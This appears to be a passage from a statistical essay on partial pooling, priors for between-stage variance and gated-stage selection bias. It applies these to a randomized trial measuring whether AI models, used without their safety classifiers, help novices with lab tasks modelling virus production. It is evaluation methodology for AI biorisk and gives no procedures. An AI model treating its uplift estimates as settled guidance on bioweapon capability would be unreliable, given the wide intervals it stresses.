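Another plausible predictor is how easily people can find the necessary information online. AI has less to add where a search already turns up the answer. The long design problem in Zhang and colleagues' study fits this pattern, since everyone received the key paper and the AI users gained nothing overall. Before the trial, experts could rate how easy the information for each stage is to find.

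Zhang and colleagues' results suggest caution in using another natural predictor, the AI's score when it works alone. Novices using AI did not simply reproduce the models' performance. On one set of questions, the novices scored 0.253, while the best model alone scored 0.492. On another, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211.

Difficulty needs particular care because measuring it by the control arm's success rate puts the same data into both the predictor and the effect. If the control group does badly by chance, the stage looks harder and the uplift looks larger, which creates a false link between difficulty and uplift. Difficulty ratings or pilot data from other people avoid this problem.

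There is no exact rule, but five stages can support one predictor at most. Five estimates contain four independent differences from their average. One predictor leaves three of these for estimating tau, and a second leaves two, the same number as three stages with no predictors. Four predictors would fit any results perfectly. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, warns that adding predictors increases the number of groups needed to estimate tau without a more informative prior.

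The analyst also has to choose the predictor before seeing the results. There are 15 ways to divide five stages into two groups, and one of them will usually seem to explain the results well. Even a division chosen in advance can mislead. If all five true effects are equal and the estimates are equally precise, the two text-based stages still have a one in ten chance of having the two highest estimates. And if those stages are also the easiest and have the most information online, the analyst can't tell from five stages which of these differences matters.

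### What tau means in practice

Tau is on the log odds scale, which few people have intuitions about, so it is easier to judge as a multiplying factor. If the effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of stages have odds ratios within a factor of exp(1.96 × tau) of the typical odds ratio.

| tau | Factor | 95% of stages if the typical odds ratio is 2 | Weight on the average at a standard error of 0.4 |
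|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 to 3.6 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 to 5.3 | 39% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.3 to 14 | 14% |

At a tau of 0.1, AI has much the same effect at every stage, and an analyst could treat the stages as having one common effect. At 0.5, AI roughly quintuples the odds at some stages and slightly reduces them at others. At 1, the average effect is a poor guide to the effect at any particular stage. The last column uses the shrinkage formula to give the share of a stage's estimate that comes from its own data, which is 6% at a tau of 0.1 and 61% at 0.5.

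### Why a few stages reveal little about tau

The estimates vary because of both chance and real differences between stages. If every stage's estimate has standard error s, the variance of the estimates is s² + tau² on average. A common estimate of tau² is therefore the observed variance minus s², or zero if the result is negative.

With few stages, the observed variance is very unreliable. Suppose there are five stages, s is 0.4 and the true tau is 0.5. The variance of the estimates should be 0.41, but in 95% of repeated trials it would fall between 0.05 and 1.14. The resulting estimates of tau range from zero to about 1, so the stages could be pooled completely or hardly at all.

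Adding participants improves the estimate of tau only up to a point, because the number of stages also limits its precision. Even if a study measured the effect at each of five stages perfectly, the 95% interval for tau would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the standard deviation of those effects. With three stages, it would run from 0.5 to 6.3 times.

An estimate of zero is common even when the stages really differ. The table gives the probability of a zero estimate when each stage has a standard error of 0.4.

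| True tau | Three stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 18% |
| 1 | 13% | 3% |

The eight coaching programmes are a real example, since their estimates varied less than chance alone would typically produce. The problem can also occur with ten groups. In *Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors*, Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2012) simulated ten groups whose true effects had a standard deviation half as large as the noise. In 37% of cases, the most likely spread, judged from the data alone, was zero.

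If software treats the zero as exact, it gives every stage the same estimate and intervals that are too narrow. Chung and colleagues describe a study of American voting in which the link between income and voting varied by state. For one election year the estimated spread was zero, which implied that a few characteristics of the states explained their differences perfectly. They regard that as an artefact of the estimate. In the invented trial above, the point estimate of tau also fell to zero once the model included the type of stage.

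Their remedy adds the logarithm of tau to the log likelihood, which measures how well each value of tau fits the data. When the best-fitting value is zero, the log likelihood near zero is roughly −tau²/(2 × SE²), where SE is the standard error of the tau estimate. Adding log(tau) moves the maximum to tau = SE. The published version, *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013), also shows that the adjusted estimate is close to the posterior median under a noninformative prior.

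### Choosing a prior for tau

A full Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of tau instead of relying on a single one. But it needs a prior for tau, and with three to five stages that prior strongly influences the results.

A uniform prior treats all values of tau as equally likely. Gelman found that it worked well for the coaching programmes in eight schools, where the posterior lay mostly below 20 points. When he repeated the analysis with only the first three schools, the posterior had an extremely long upper tail, with values far above the 100 points he considered a realistic limit for the spread. Such values lead to too little shrinkage. With one or two groups, a uniform prior gives no usable posterior.

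For the three schools, Gelman replaced the uniform prior with a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and declines slowly. Its scale is its median, which he set to 25, somewhat more than he expected the true spread to be. This removed most of the unrealistic tail and had little effect on the smaller values that the data supported. He recommends starting with a uniform prior when there are about five or more groups, and using the half-Cauchy or a related distribution when there are fewer.

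The half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, declines much faster at high values. It therefore protects better against absurdly large estimates of tau, but it also pulls the estimate down when there is strong evidence that the stages differ that much. In a later blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), Gelman wrote that he had come to favour a half-normal with a standard deviation of 1.

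Analysts long used inverse-gamma priors on tau² because these priors simplify the computation. With small parameters, such as 0.001 and 0.001, they look noninformative but concentrate near zero. The data cannot fully correct for this concentration because they can never rule out a tau of zero. In the eight-schools example, the inverse-gamma priors lowered the estimated spread and increased the shrinkage. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for the half-Cauchy over the inverse-gamma as the default.

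An inverse-gamma prior can err in the other direction when the scale changes. With both parameters set to 1, Gelman's prior favoured values of tau between 0.5 and 5, which are small on a test scored from 200 to 800. On the log odds scale, the same prior gives less than a 2% chance that tau is below 0.5, so it nearly rules out stages that are moderately alike.

The next table shows results for the invented five-stage trial under these priors, with the predictor left out. The final column gives the first stage's odds ratio with tau set at its posterior median. The estimate from that stage's data alone is 4.5.

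| Prior for tau | Posterior median of tau | 97.5th percentile | Odds ratio at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.61 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Half-normal, SD 1 | 0.51 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Half-normal, SD 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Inverse-gamma (0.001, 0.001) on tau² | 0.34 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Inverse-gamma (1, 1) on tau² | 0.80 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

The half-Cauchy and the wider half-normal priors give nearly the same answer, so the choice between them matters less than the scale. The half-normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about as tight as the prior Luettgau and colleagues used for reasoning effort. It nearly erases the estimated differences between the five stages because the trial has too little data to overcome it.

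The factors in the earlier table can help an analyst choose a scale for the prior on tau. A half-normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 32% chance that tau exceeds 1, where odds ratios vary by a factor of seven or more in each direction. A standard deviation of 0.5 reduces that chance to 5%. Before the trial begins, specialists who know the stages can say which prior is more believable, and the analyst can then report how the results change under the other. With only three to five stages, the trial provides little evidence for choosing between the two.

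## A laboratory trial that pooled its tasks

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues report. It had five tasks and about 75 novices in each arm. So few people finished the harder tasks that the researchers fitted multilevel models afterwards to learn more from the data. With only five tasks, the results of such models depend a good deal on how similar the analyst assumes the tasks are.

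### Eight weeks without instructions

Participants worked in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All 153 took a four-hour course on using AI before the researchers randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. People in the AI arm could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four people in the control arm reported using AI once or occasionally, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

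The tasks were pipetting, cell culture, cloning, virus production and quantification (measuring how much of a substance a sample contains). Together they model making a virus, though the trial used only low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. Assessors decided whether each sample met the criteria for success without knowing which arm it came from.

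The core sequence was cell culture, cloning and virus production. Before the trial began, the researchers registered success at all three as the primary outcome. The main analysis includes every participant, even the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Without AI (of 76) | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
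| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| Core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The counts for each task follow from the percentages that Active Site published and the ratios in Hong and colleagues' paper. AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences is statistically significant. AI users also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

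Cell culture came closest to significance, with a one-sided P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 63%, and the P value fell to 0.025. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is one of several comparisons and because attendance could itself depend on how well the work was going. Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that "each outcome reflects a distinct laboratory skill". That reasoning is somewhat at odds with the pooled analysis, which treats the effects on those skills as draws from one distribution.

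The primary result surprised many specialists. In a survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence. That gap of 15 percentage points is well outside the trial's 95% interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points, but the expected risk ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good evidence that novices rarely complete this sequence within eight weeks, with or without AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could double their chances. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and employs one of the trial's authors, counts the new novice baseline among the trial's main benefits because experts had disagreed about it.

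### Four models for one set of results

The pooled analysis was not part of the original plan. Hong and colleagues turned to it because the low completion rates had left the planned tests with little power, and they fitted four logistic models to the five tasks. The fullest of them adds a participant effect, a_i, to the logistic model described earlier:

log[p_ik / (1 − p_ik)] = alpha_k + theta_k × AI_i + a_i

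a_i ~ Normal(0, sigma²)

Someone with a high a_i is more likely to succeed at every task, whichever arm they are in. The other three models leave out the participant effect, the pooling, or both. Hong and colleagues call a model without the participant effect "task-level", because it needs only the number of successes in each arm at each task. They call a model without pooling "independent" and one with partial pooling "hierarchical".

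They compared the models' predictive accuracy and chose the hierarchical model with participant effects. Its posterior gives a success probability for each participant at each task, and they calculated risk ratios from these probabilities.

| Quantity | Risk ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability that the ratio exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 77.8% |
| A new, "typical" task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 85.5% |

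The second row is a prediction for people and a task outside the trial. Both intervals include 1, so even after pooling, the data are compatible with AI making no difference or doing some harm.

The paper describes the priors only as "weakly informative", and with five tasks the prior on tau could still have shaped these estimates considerably.

### The same pooling by hand

The shrinkage formula requires only a log odds ratio and a standard error for each task, and both can be calculated from the counts. For cell culture, the odds of success were 53/24 with AI and 42/34 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 1.79 and a log odds ratio of 0.58. The standard error is √(1/53 + 1/24 + 1/42 + 1/34), or 0.34.

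If AI has the same effect on all five tasks, the weighted average gives a common odds ratio of 1.40, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 2.03. The usual check on that assumption is the heterogeneity statistic

Q = sum of (y_k − common effect)²/s_k²

If five independent estimates share one true effect, Q averages 4. Here it is 2.3, and more than half of that comes from cloning. The results vary less than chance alone would typically produce, so the moment estimate of tau is zero.

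As with the coaching programmes, the effects may still differ. Under a half-normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior median of tau is about 0.24 and the 97.5th percentile is about 1, so the trial is compatible with both nearly equal effects and very different ones.

The next table sets tau at 0.3. The intervals allow for uncertainty about mu but not about tau.

| Task | Odds ratio, no pooling | 95% interval | Weight on the average | Odds ratio, partial pooling | 95% interval |
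|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 1.30 | 0.59 to 2.86 | 64% | 1.36 | 0.78 to 2.37 |
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 0.92 to 3.46 | 56% | 1.55 | 0.93 to 2.58 |
| Cloning | 0.82 | 0.35 to 1.91 | 67% | 1.17 | 0.66 to 2.08 |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 0.67 to 4.09 | 70% | 1.46 | 0.81 to 2.64 |
| Quantification | 1.65 | 0.51 to 5.28 | 80% | 1.44 | 0.76 to 2.73 |

The average across tasks contributes more than half of each task's pooled estimate, and four fifths of the estimate for quantification. Pooling narrows the range of the tasks' odds ratios from 0.82 to 1.79 down to 1.17 to 1.55.

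Pooling reverses the direction of the estimated effect for cloning. The probability that AI helped is about 32% using only the cloning data and a flat prior, and about 70% after pooling. The pooled estimate stays above 1 for any tau below about 0.55, a range that contains about 85% of tau's posterior under the half-normal prior. So an analyst who pools these tasks will probably report that AI helps with cloning, even though fewer AI users than controls succeeded at it.

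Whether that is an improvement depends on whether cloning really differed from the other tasks. The raw difference is tiny, at 12 successes against 14, and different results for two or three people would have reversed it. But there is a specific reason to think cloning was different, because it was the task for which the AI models often recommended the wrong materials. AI users sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the controls but got them right at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues learned this after the trial, from transcripts and request logs. An analyst who had expected it beforehand could not have called the five effects exchangeable, and the ordinary model cannot use the information now.

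The published "effective number of parameters" suggests that tau is about 0.3. Cross-validation software reports this number, which falls as a model pools more. It is 10.0 for the independent task-level model, which has five baselines and five effects, and 7.2 for the hierarchical model. At a tau of 0.3, the formulas above count the five effects as about 2.3 effective parameters, which makes 7.3 with the five baselines.

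The main weakness of the hand calculation is that it treats the five estimates as independent, although the same people attempted all five tasks. If the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of 0.2 and the standard errors are roughly equal, the variance of the average effect is 1.8 times as large, and the interval for the common odds ratio widens from 0.97–2.03 to about 0.85–2.31. Correlated errors also make the estimates more alike, so Q would average only 3.2 if the true effects were identical. That average is still above the observed Q of 2.3, so the moment estimate of tau stays at zero, as it does for any correlation up to about 0.42.

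### What cross-validation could and couldn't decide

Hong and colleagues compared their four models by leave-one-out cross-validation. This method predicts each result from all the others, takes the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual result, and adds up the logarithms. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Participant effect | Partial pooling | Score | Effective parameters |
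|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level, independent | no | no | −364.9 | 10.0 |
| Task-level, hierarchical | no | yes | −362.7 | 7.2 |
| Participant-level, independent | yes | no | −310.8 | 97.9 |
| Participant-level, hierarchical | yes | yes | −309.0 | 94.4 |

The first score can be checked against the counts given earlier. If each arm has its own success rate at each task, the log likelihood of the 765 results (153 people at five tasks) is −354.8. Subtracting the number of parameters, ten, is a standard approximation to cross-validation and gives −364.8, within 0.1 of the reported score. This agreement supports the recovered counts and shows that the task-level scores refer to individual results and can be compared with the others.

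Adding participant effects improves the model's score by about 54 points over 765 results, which means it assigns each observed result a probability about 7% higher on average. The improvement isn't surprising, because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at others. Nine people completed the core sequence, compared with the two or three expected if success at each task were unrelated to success at the others. The rule that people had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production explains some of the excess, but even with that rule, only about four would be expected to complete the sequence by chance.

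Pooling the tasks improves the score by 1.8 points with participant effects and 2.2 without them. The 1.8-point gain means that the model gives each result a probability about 0.2% higher on average. Each score has a standard error of about 16. This overstates the uncertainty in a comparison, since all the models predict the same results, but a gain of 1.8 would be small even if it were exact. Among participants with good attendance, the gain is 1.4. The scores strongly support including participant effects but provide little evidence for or against pooling.

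That result was almost inevitable, because when the method leaves out one person's result at cloning, about 75 other people in the same arm have still attempted it, and their results predict the missing one well enough without data from the other tasks. Pooling matters far more for predicting a task that nobody attempted. Testing that would require leaving out whole tasks one at a time, and the trial had only five.

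Hong and colleagues report that all four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. They take the similarity as a sign of robustness, which is fair for the average. The differences matter more to anyone interested in a particular task, because its estimate depends on a modelling choice that the data barely inform.

### What the bound of 2.62 covers

Hong and colleagues write that average uplift per task is probably modest, with effects above 2.6-fold excluded. That limit is the upper end of the interval for a new task. By coincidence, 2.62 is also the upper limit of the ordinary confidence interval for the core sequence, but that interval uses no pooling and describes uplift on the sequence, not on a new task.

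The model's upper bound of 2.62 applies to one hypothetical task drawn from the same distribution as the five in the trial. Individual tasks in the trial could have higher ratios. Without pooling, the upper limits are 3.3 for virus production and 4.4 for quantification. The hand calculation with a tau of 0.3 lowers them to about 2.2 and 2.5, if the control arm's success rates are treated as exact. Almost all of that reduction comes from the data on the other tasks.

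The bound also does not apply to the largest effect among several new tasks. Each new task has a 2.5% probability of an effect above 2.62, the upper end of the 95% interval. For five new tasks, the probability that at least one exceeds it could be as high as 12%, but it would be lower to the extent that the uncertainty is about an average the tasks share.

The difficulty of the new task also matters because the bound is on a risk ratio, which has a lower maximum when more controls succeed. In pipetting, 78% of controls succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.29 even if every AI user had succeeded. The maximum for cell culture was 1.81. Two of the five tasks were therefore too easy to show a ratio of 2.62. A prediction for an unobserved task has to allow for easy tasks, which limit the ratio, as well as hard ones.

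The next table repeats the prediction by hand for three values of tau, again treating the five estimates as independent. The last two columns convert the upper limit of the odds ratio into risk ratios for a hard task and a moderate one.

| tau | 95% interval for a new task's odds ratio | Upper risk ratio if 10% succeed without AI | Upper risk ratio if 50% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 to 2.03 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
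| 0.3 | 0.66 to 2.93 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 to 4.33 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

For a hard task, the upper limit nearly doubles as tau goes from 0 to 0.5, and we cannot distinguish those values using the trial's data. A bound near 2.6 is reasonable for a task of mixed or unknown difficulty, but I would not rely on it for a task that few novices can do unaided, which is usually the kind that worries people.

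*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an early discussion of the trial, misdescribes the 1.4 estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The estimate is a ratio of success rates for whole tasks. The results on intermediate steps come from separate models that did not pool the tasks. The same discussion contrasts the trial with Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, where AI users were "roughly 4x more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio comparable to 1.4 is about 3.4.

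The contrast still shows which tasks "typical" covers. A ratio of 3.4 is above the bound of 2.62, which would look too low if the possible tasks included written or computer-based work of the kind Zhang and colleagues studied. The prediction therefore makes sense only for hands-on tasks like those in the trial.

### A ratio of 0.79 that became 1.32

The model estimates that AI raises the chance of completing the core sequence by about a third (a ratio of 1.32), although fewer people completed it with AI than without it. The AI arm had four completers and would have needed six or seven to produce that ratio in the raw data.

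Pooling the tasks is legitimate. The raw ratio depends on nine people, and Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change it substantially. The model uses all 279 successes in the trial, most of them at tasks where AI users did slightly better. On the three core tasks together, the AI arm had 79 successes and the control arm had 65. If successes at different tasks were independent, the ratio for the sequence would be the product of the three risk ratios, 1.25 × 0.85 × 1.54, or about 1.6. The model's estimate of 1.32 is cautious by comparison.

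But in the AI arm, the same person succeeded at multiple tasks less often. Of the people who succeeded at virus production, five of nine in the control arm completed the whole sequence, compared with four of fourteen in the AI arm. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the difference. It is also possible that AI helped some weaker participants through one task without making them able to do the rest. A model whose participant effects work the same way in both arms cannot represent that second possibility, and will attribute the AI arm's lower completion rate to chance.

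Pooling cuts the width of the interval on the log scale by about half, from 0.24 to 2.62 in the raw data to 0.69 to 2.35 in the model. Matching that precision by recruitment alone would take nearly four times as many participants, or around 600 people. Pooling is appealing because even the actual trial, by METR's account, cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

The pooled model's narrower interval holds only if the model is about right, so readers need to know which interval they are looking at. Active Site's public summary gives the raw completion rates, 5% and 7%, followed by a best estimate of uplift for the average novice of between 0.69 and 2.4. That range comes from the pooled model, but someone reading quickly would assume it comes from the two percentages. The completion rates by themselves are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters.

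The distinction could affect how people judge the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future repeat of the study showed fivefold uplift. Their estimates of biological risk converged on a much narrower range after they saw the 2025 results and each other's forecasts. Both of the trial's intervals for the core sequence exclude a fivefold ratio, so ruling that out doesn't require the model, but ruling out a ratio of 2.5 does.

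### What the tasks left out

The trial has some limits that no statistical model can fix. The researchers provided the laboratory, the equipment and an inventory of materials, so the trial contains no information about acquisition or about setting up a workplace. The pooled model's prediction for a "typical" task does not extend to acquisition, because the trial measured nothing similar. The researchers also simplified some tasks, particularly cloning, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from the results that novices could set up a working laboratory or carry out a complete project without further expertise or resources.

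They also caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and people may get better at using them or build better tools around them. Two fifths of the participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. METR adds that a trial of this kind measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. A credible interval covers only the uncertainty about the effect of these models on similar people under the same conditions.

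Finally, the authors urge caution in comparing tasks. Participants chose which tasks to attempt and when, the researchers released some tasks weeks after others, and only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Since more AI users succeeded at cell culture, more of them had the chance to try virus production. Part of the apparent uplift in virus production may therefore come from uplift in cell culture, and the pooled model counts that part in both tasks.

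## Stages that must be passed in order

So far, every participant has attempted every stage. In a real project, people can't start a later stage without the results of the earlier ones, and a trial may keep that rule. In such a trial, researchers observe only the conditional pass rate, the share of people reaching a stage who pass it.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial mixed the two designs. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, but not before they could attempt cloning. Everyone had to start with pipetting, although people who hadn't reached a minimum standard by the tenth day could move on anyway.

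When stages are gated, the sample shrinks quickly. If 75 people start in each arm and 60% pass each stage, 45 per arm reach the second stage and about 10 reach the fifth. With no true effect, the standard error of the log odds ratio rises from 0.33 at the first stage to 0.93 at the fifth. If tau is 0.4, the average effect gets 41% of the weight in the partially pooled estimate at the first stage and 84% at the fifth.

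### The sequential model

Let q_ik be the probability that person i passes stage k, given that they reached it. The sequential model is

log[q_ik / (1 − q_ik)] = alpha_k + theta_k × AI_i + a_i

The right-hand side and the distributions of theta_k and a_i are the same as in the earlier logistic model with participant effects, but the data differ. A participant who passes the first stage and fails the second contributes one success, one failure and no data for later stages.

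Statisticians also call this the continuation-ratio model, and Buis lists several other names for it in *Linking process to outcome*. In their tutorial *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) recommend it when people can reach a higher category only by passing through all the lower ones. Their example is how long marriages lasted before divorce, since a couple can divorce in the seventh year only if they stayed married for the first six.

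The probability of stopping at stage k is the probability of passing every earlier stage and then failing that one:

q_1 × q_2 × ... × q_(k−1) × (1 − q_k)

Once the parameters are fixed, the model is equivalent to a separate binomial model at each step, as *Bayesian Unit-level Modeling of Categorical Survey Data with a Longitudinal Design* (2025) explains. The analyst can therefore pool the stage effects to any degree, from not at all to completely.

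The model treats the two ends of the scale differently, so reversing the order of the categories changes the results. *Structured Mixture of Continuation-ratio Logits Models for Ordinal Regression* (2022) contrasts this with cumulative models, which give equivalent results in either direction. The direction matters for an opinion scale with no natural starting point, but an attack chain has a fixed order.

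### One odds ratio for every step

The most common cumulative model is the proportional-odds model. It describes how far each person got, using the odds of getting past stage k among everyone who started:

log[P(past stage k) / P(not past stage k)] = alpha_k + theta × AI_i

Here theta has no subscript, so AI multiplies the odds of getting past each stage by the same number, and the model pools the stages completely. It treats progress as one continuous quantity that the stages divide into sections. *Bayesian Ordinal Analysis of Cereal Growth Stage Data from Oat Trials* (2026) considers both models for plants that pass through fixed stages of growth. It adopts the sequential model because that model describes whether a plant advanced from the stage it had reached, and it does not change that choice on the basis of cross-validation.

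A single odds ratio can hide which stage the AI helps with. In a hypothetical three-stage chain, people without AI pass each stage 50% of the time, so 12.5% complete the chain. If the AI raises the pass rate to 80% at one stage and has no effect on the other two, completion rises to 20%, regardless of which stage improved.

| Stage where AI helps | Odds ratio for getting past stage 1 | Past stage 2 | Past stage 3 | Single odds ratio |
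|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 2.7 |
| Second | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| Third | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

The last column approximates the estimate a proportional-odds model would give in a large study. That model would make an AI that helps only at the start look very useful throughout, and one that helps only at the end look almost useless. If people do not differ in ability, the sequential model would give an odds ratio of 4 at the stage where AI helps and 1 at the others.

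*Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* (2020) notes that giving the proportional-odds model a separate effect at each step usually improves its fit but can produce impossible predictions. The predicted share of people getting past the third stage can exceed the share getting past the second, which implies a negative probability of stopping in between. Bürkner's software package, brms, which Hong and colleagues used, therefore does not allow separate effects in this model, though it does allow them in sequential models.

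The proportional-odds model does have one important advantage over the sequential model, which compares only the participants who reached each step. At every step, the proportional-odds model compares everyone assigned to AI with everyone assigned to the control arm, so random assignment keeps the comparison fair.

### The steps of the laboratory tasks

Hong and colleagues also examined partial progress in the laboratory trial by dividing the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counting how many people in each arm completed each one. The AI arm had the higher completion rate at every step except the final step of cloning.

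They then fitted a separate proportional-odds model to each task, using the furthest step each person had reached. The posterior probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. Unlike the main Bayesian analysis, this one pooled the steps within each task completely and did not pool the tasks.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps overlap. Anyone who finishes a task also counts at every earlier step, so an early lead tends to persist. The first step of each task was reporting that you had started it. In three of the four tasks, the second step was requesting materials, whether or not they were the right ones. Even if AI had only encouraged more people to start, it would probably have raised the counts at many later steps.

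A single odds ratio can hide differences between stages, as it does for cloning. The lowest of the four probabilities was 81%, so under the model AI probably helped with cloning too, even though fewer AI users than controls finished it. Participants had to reach a milestone before finishing, and 22 AI users and 18 controls reached it. The odds ratio was 1.29 for reaching the milestone but 0.82 for finishing the task.

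The milestone and success counts also give the conditional pass rate for the last part of three tasks:

| Task | Finished after the milestone, without AI | With AI | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 49 (86%) | 53 of 58 (91%) | 1.77 | 0.52 to 5.97 |
| Cloning | 14 of 18 (78%) | 12 of 22 (55%) | 0.34 | 0.09 to 1.38 |
| Quantification | 5 of 7 (71%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 0.53 | 0.08 to 3.76 |

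Virus production is missing from the table because people could succeed at it without meeting its registered milestone, so the milestone was not a true stage. Fourteen AI users succeeded at the task, but only ten met the milestone. The step analysis replaced the milestone with a looser criterion.

In two of the three tasks, AI users who reached the milestone were less likely to finish than controls who reached it. The intervals are so wide that chance could explain both results. But a much larger trial could show the same pattern even if AI did no harm at the last step.

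### Why random assignment does not protect later stages

Suppose each arm has 100 people, half of them strong and half weak. All the strong people pass the first stage, as do 20% of the weak people without AI and 80% with it. AI makes no difference at the second stage, where 60% of the strong people and 20% of the weak people who reach it pass.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong people who reach stage 2 | 50 | 50 |
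| Weak people who reach stage 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Strong people who pass stage 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Weak people who pass stage 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Conditional pass rate at stage 2 | 32 of 60 (53%) | 38 of 90 (42%) |

The conditional pass rate at the second stage is 11 percentage points lower with AI, although AI makes nobody less likely to pass. The rate falls because 30 more weak participants reached that stage with AI, and most of them failed there. A sequential model without a participant effect would give an odds ratio of 6 at the first stage and 0.64 at the second. If the model also pooled the stages, the false result at the second would lower the estimated average effect, which would in turn lower the estimates for other stages.

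Random assignment made the two arms alike at the start of the trial, but by the second stage AI has influenced who remains. According to *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026), whenever the treatment in a randomised trial affects survival, the survivors in each arm are different populations, and comparing them need not give a causal effect in either.

This kind of selection can also conceal real uplift. Suppose instead that AI raises the second-stage pass rate by 10 percentage points for everyone, to 70% for the strong and 30% for the weak. Of the 90 AI users who reach that stage, 47 would pass, or 52%. The control arm's rate would still be 53%, so an analyst would see no uplift even though AI raised everyone's chance of passing.

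The bias can also go the other way. If AI mainly helps already fairly capable people pass the first stage, those who reach the second stage with AI may be stronger than those who reach it without. The AI arm may also have more time for later stages. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI users succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, which would have given them more time for virus production before the trial ended.

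### Ways to make the comparison fair

One remedy is to give people who fail a stage a finished version of what it should have produced, so that everyone attempts every stage. In the original example, all 100 people in each arm would then attempt the second stage and 40 in each would pass, which correctly shows no effect. Hong and colleagues did this in part. They provided ready-made materials for virus production, so participants did not need to have finished cloning.

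Supplying inputs removes the selection but changes what researchers measure. In a real project, people work with whatever they made earlier, flaws included, and they may have learned something by making it. The supplied stage also includes people who would never have reached it on their own. Multiplying the two pass rates therefore gives the wrong completion rate for the whole chain. In the example, this gives 24% without AI (0.6 × 0.4) and 36% with it (0.9 × 0.4), which suggests that AI raises completion by half. The true rates are 32% and 38%, an increase of less than a fifth.

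Adding participant effects to the model is meant to adjust for ability without changing the trial. If researchers had recorded who was strong and who was weak, they could compare participants of similar ability and would find no effect at the second stage in either group. Otherwise, the model has to infer ability from performance, and a gated chain provides very little information about it, because everyone who reaches the second stage has the same record, a single pass.

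With two gated stages, each arm provides a pass rate at the first stage and a conditional pass rate at the second, so the two arms together provide four numbers. The sequential model has five unknowns (two intercepts, two AI effects and sigma, the standard deviation of the participant effects). For any value of sigma, the other four can be chosen to fit the data perfectly, so these pass rates alone cannot determine sigma. In the example, a sigma of 0 gives an odds ratio of 0.64 at the second stage, a sigma of 2 gives an odds ratio of 1.0, and larger values make AI look helpful.

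More gated stages don't solve this, because each one adds two numbers and two unknowns. Partial pooling lets the model estimate sigma, but only by assuming that effects are similar across stages, so the correction for selection depends on that assumption too. Results from tasks that everyone attempted, or a separate measure of skill, would provide better information.

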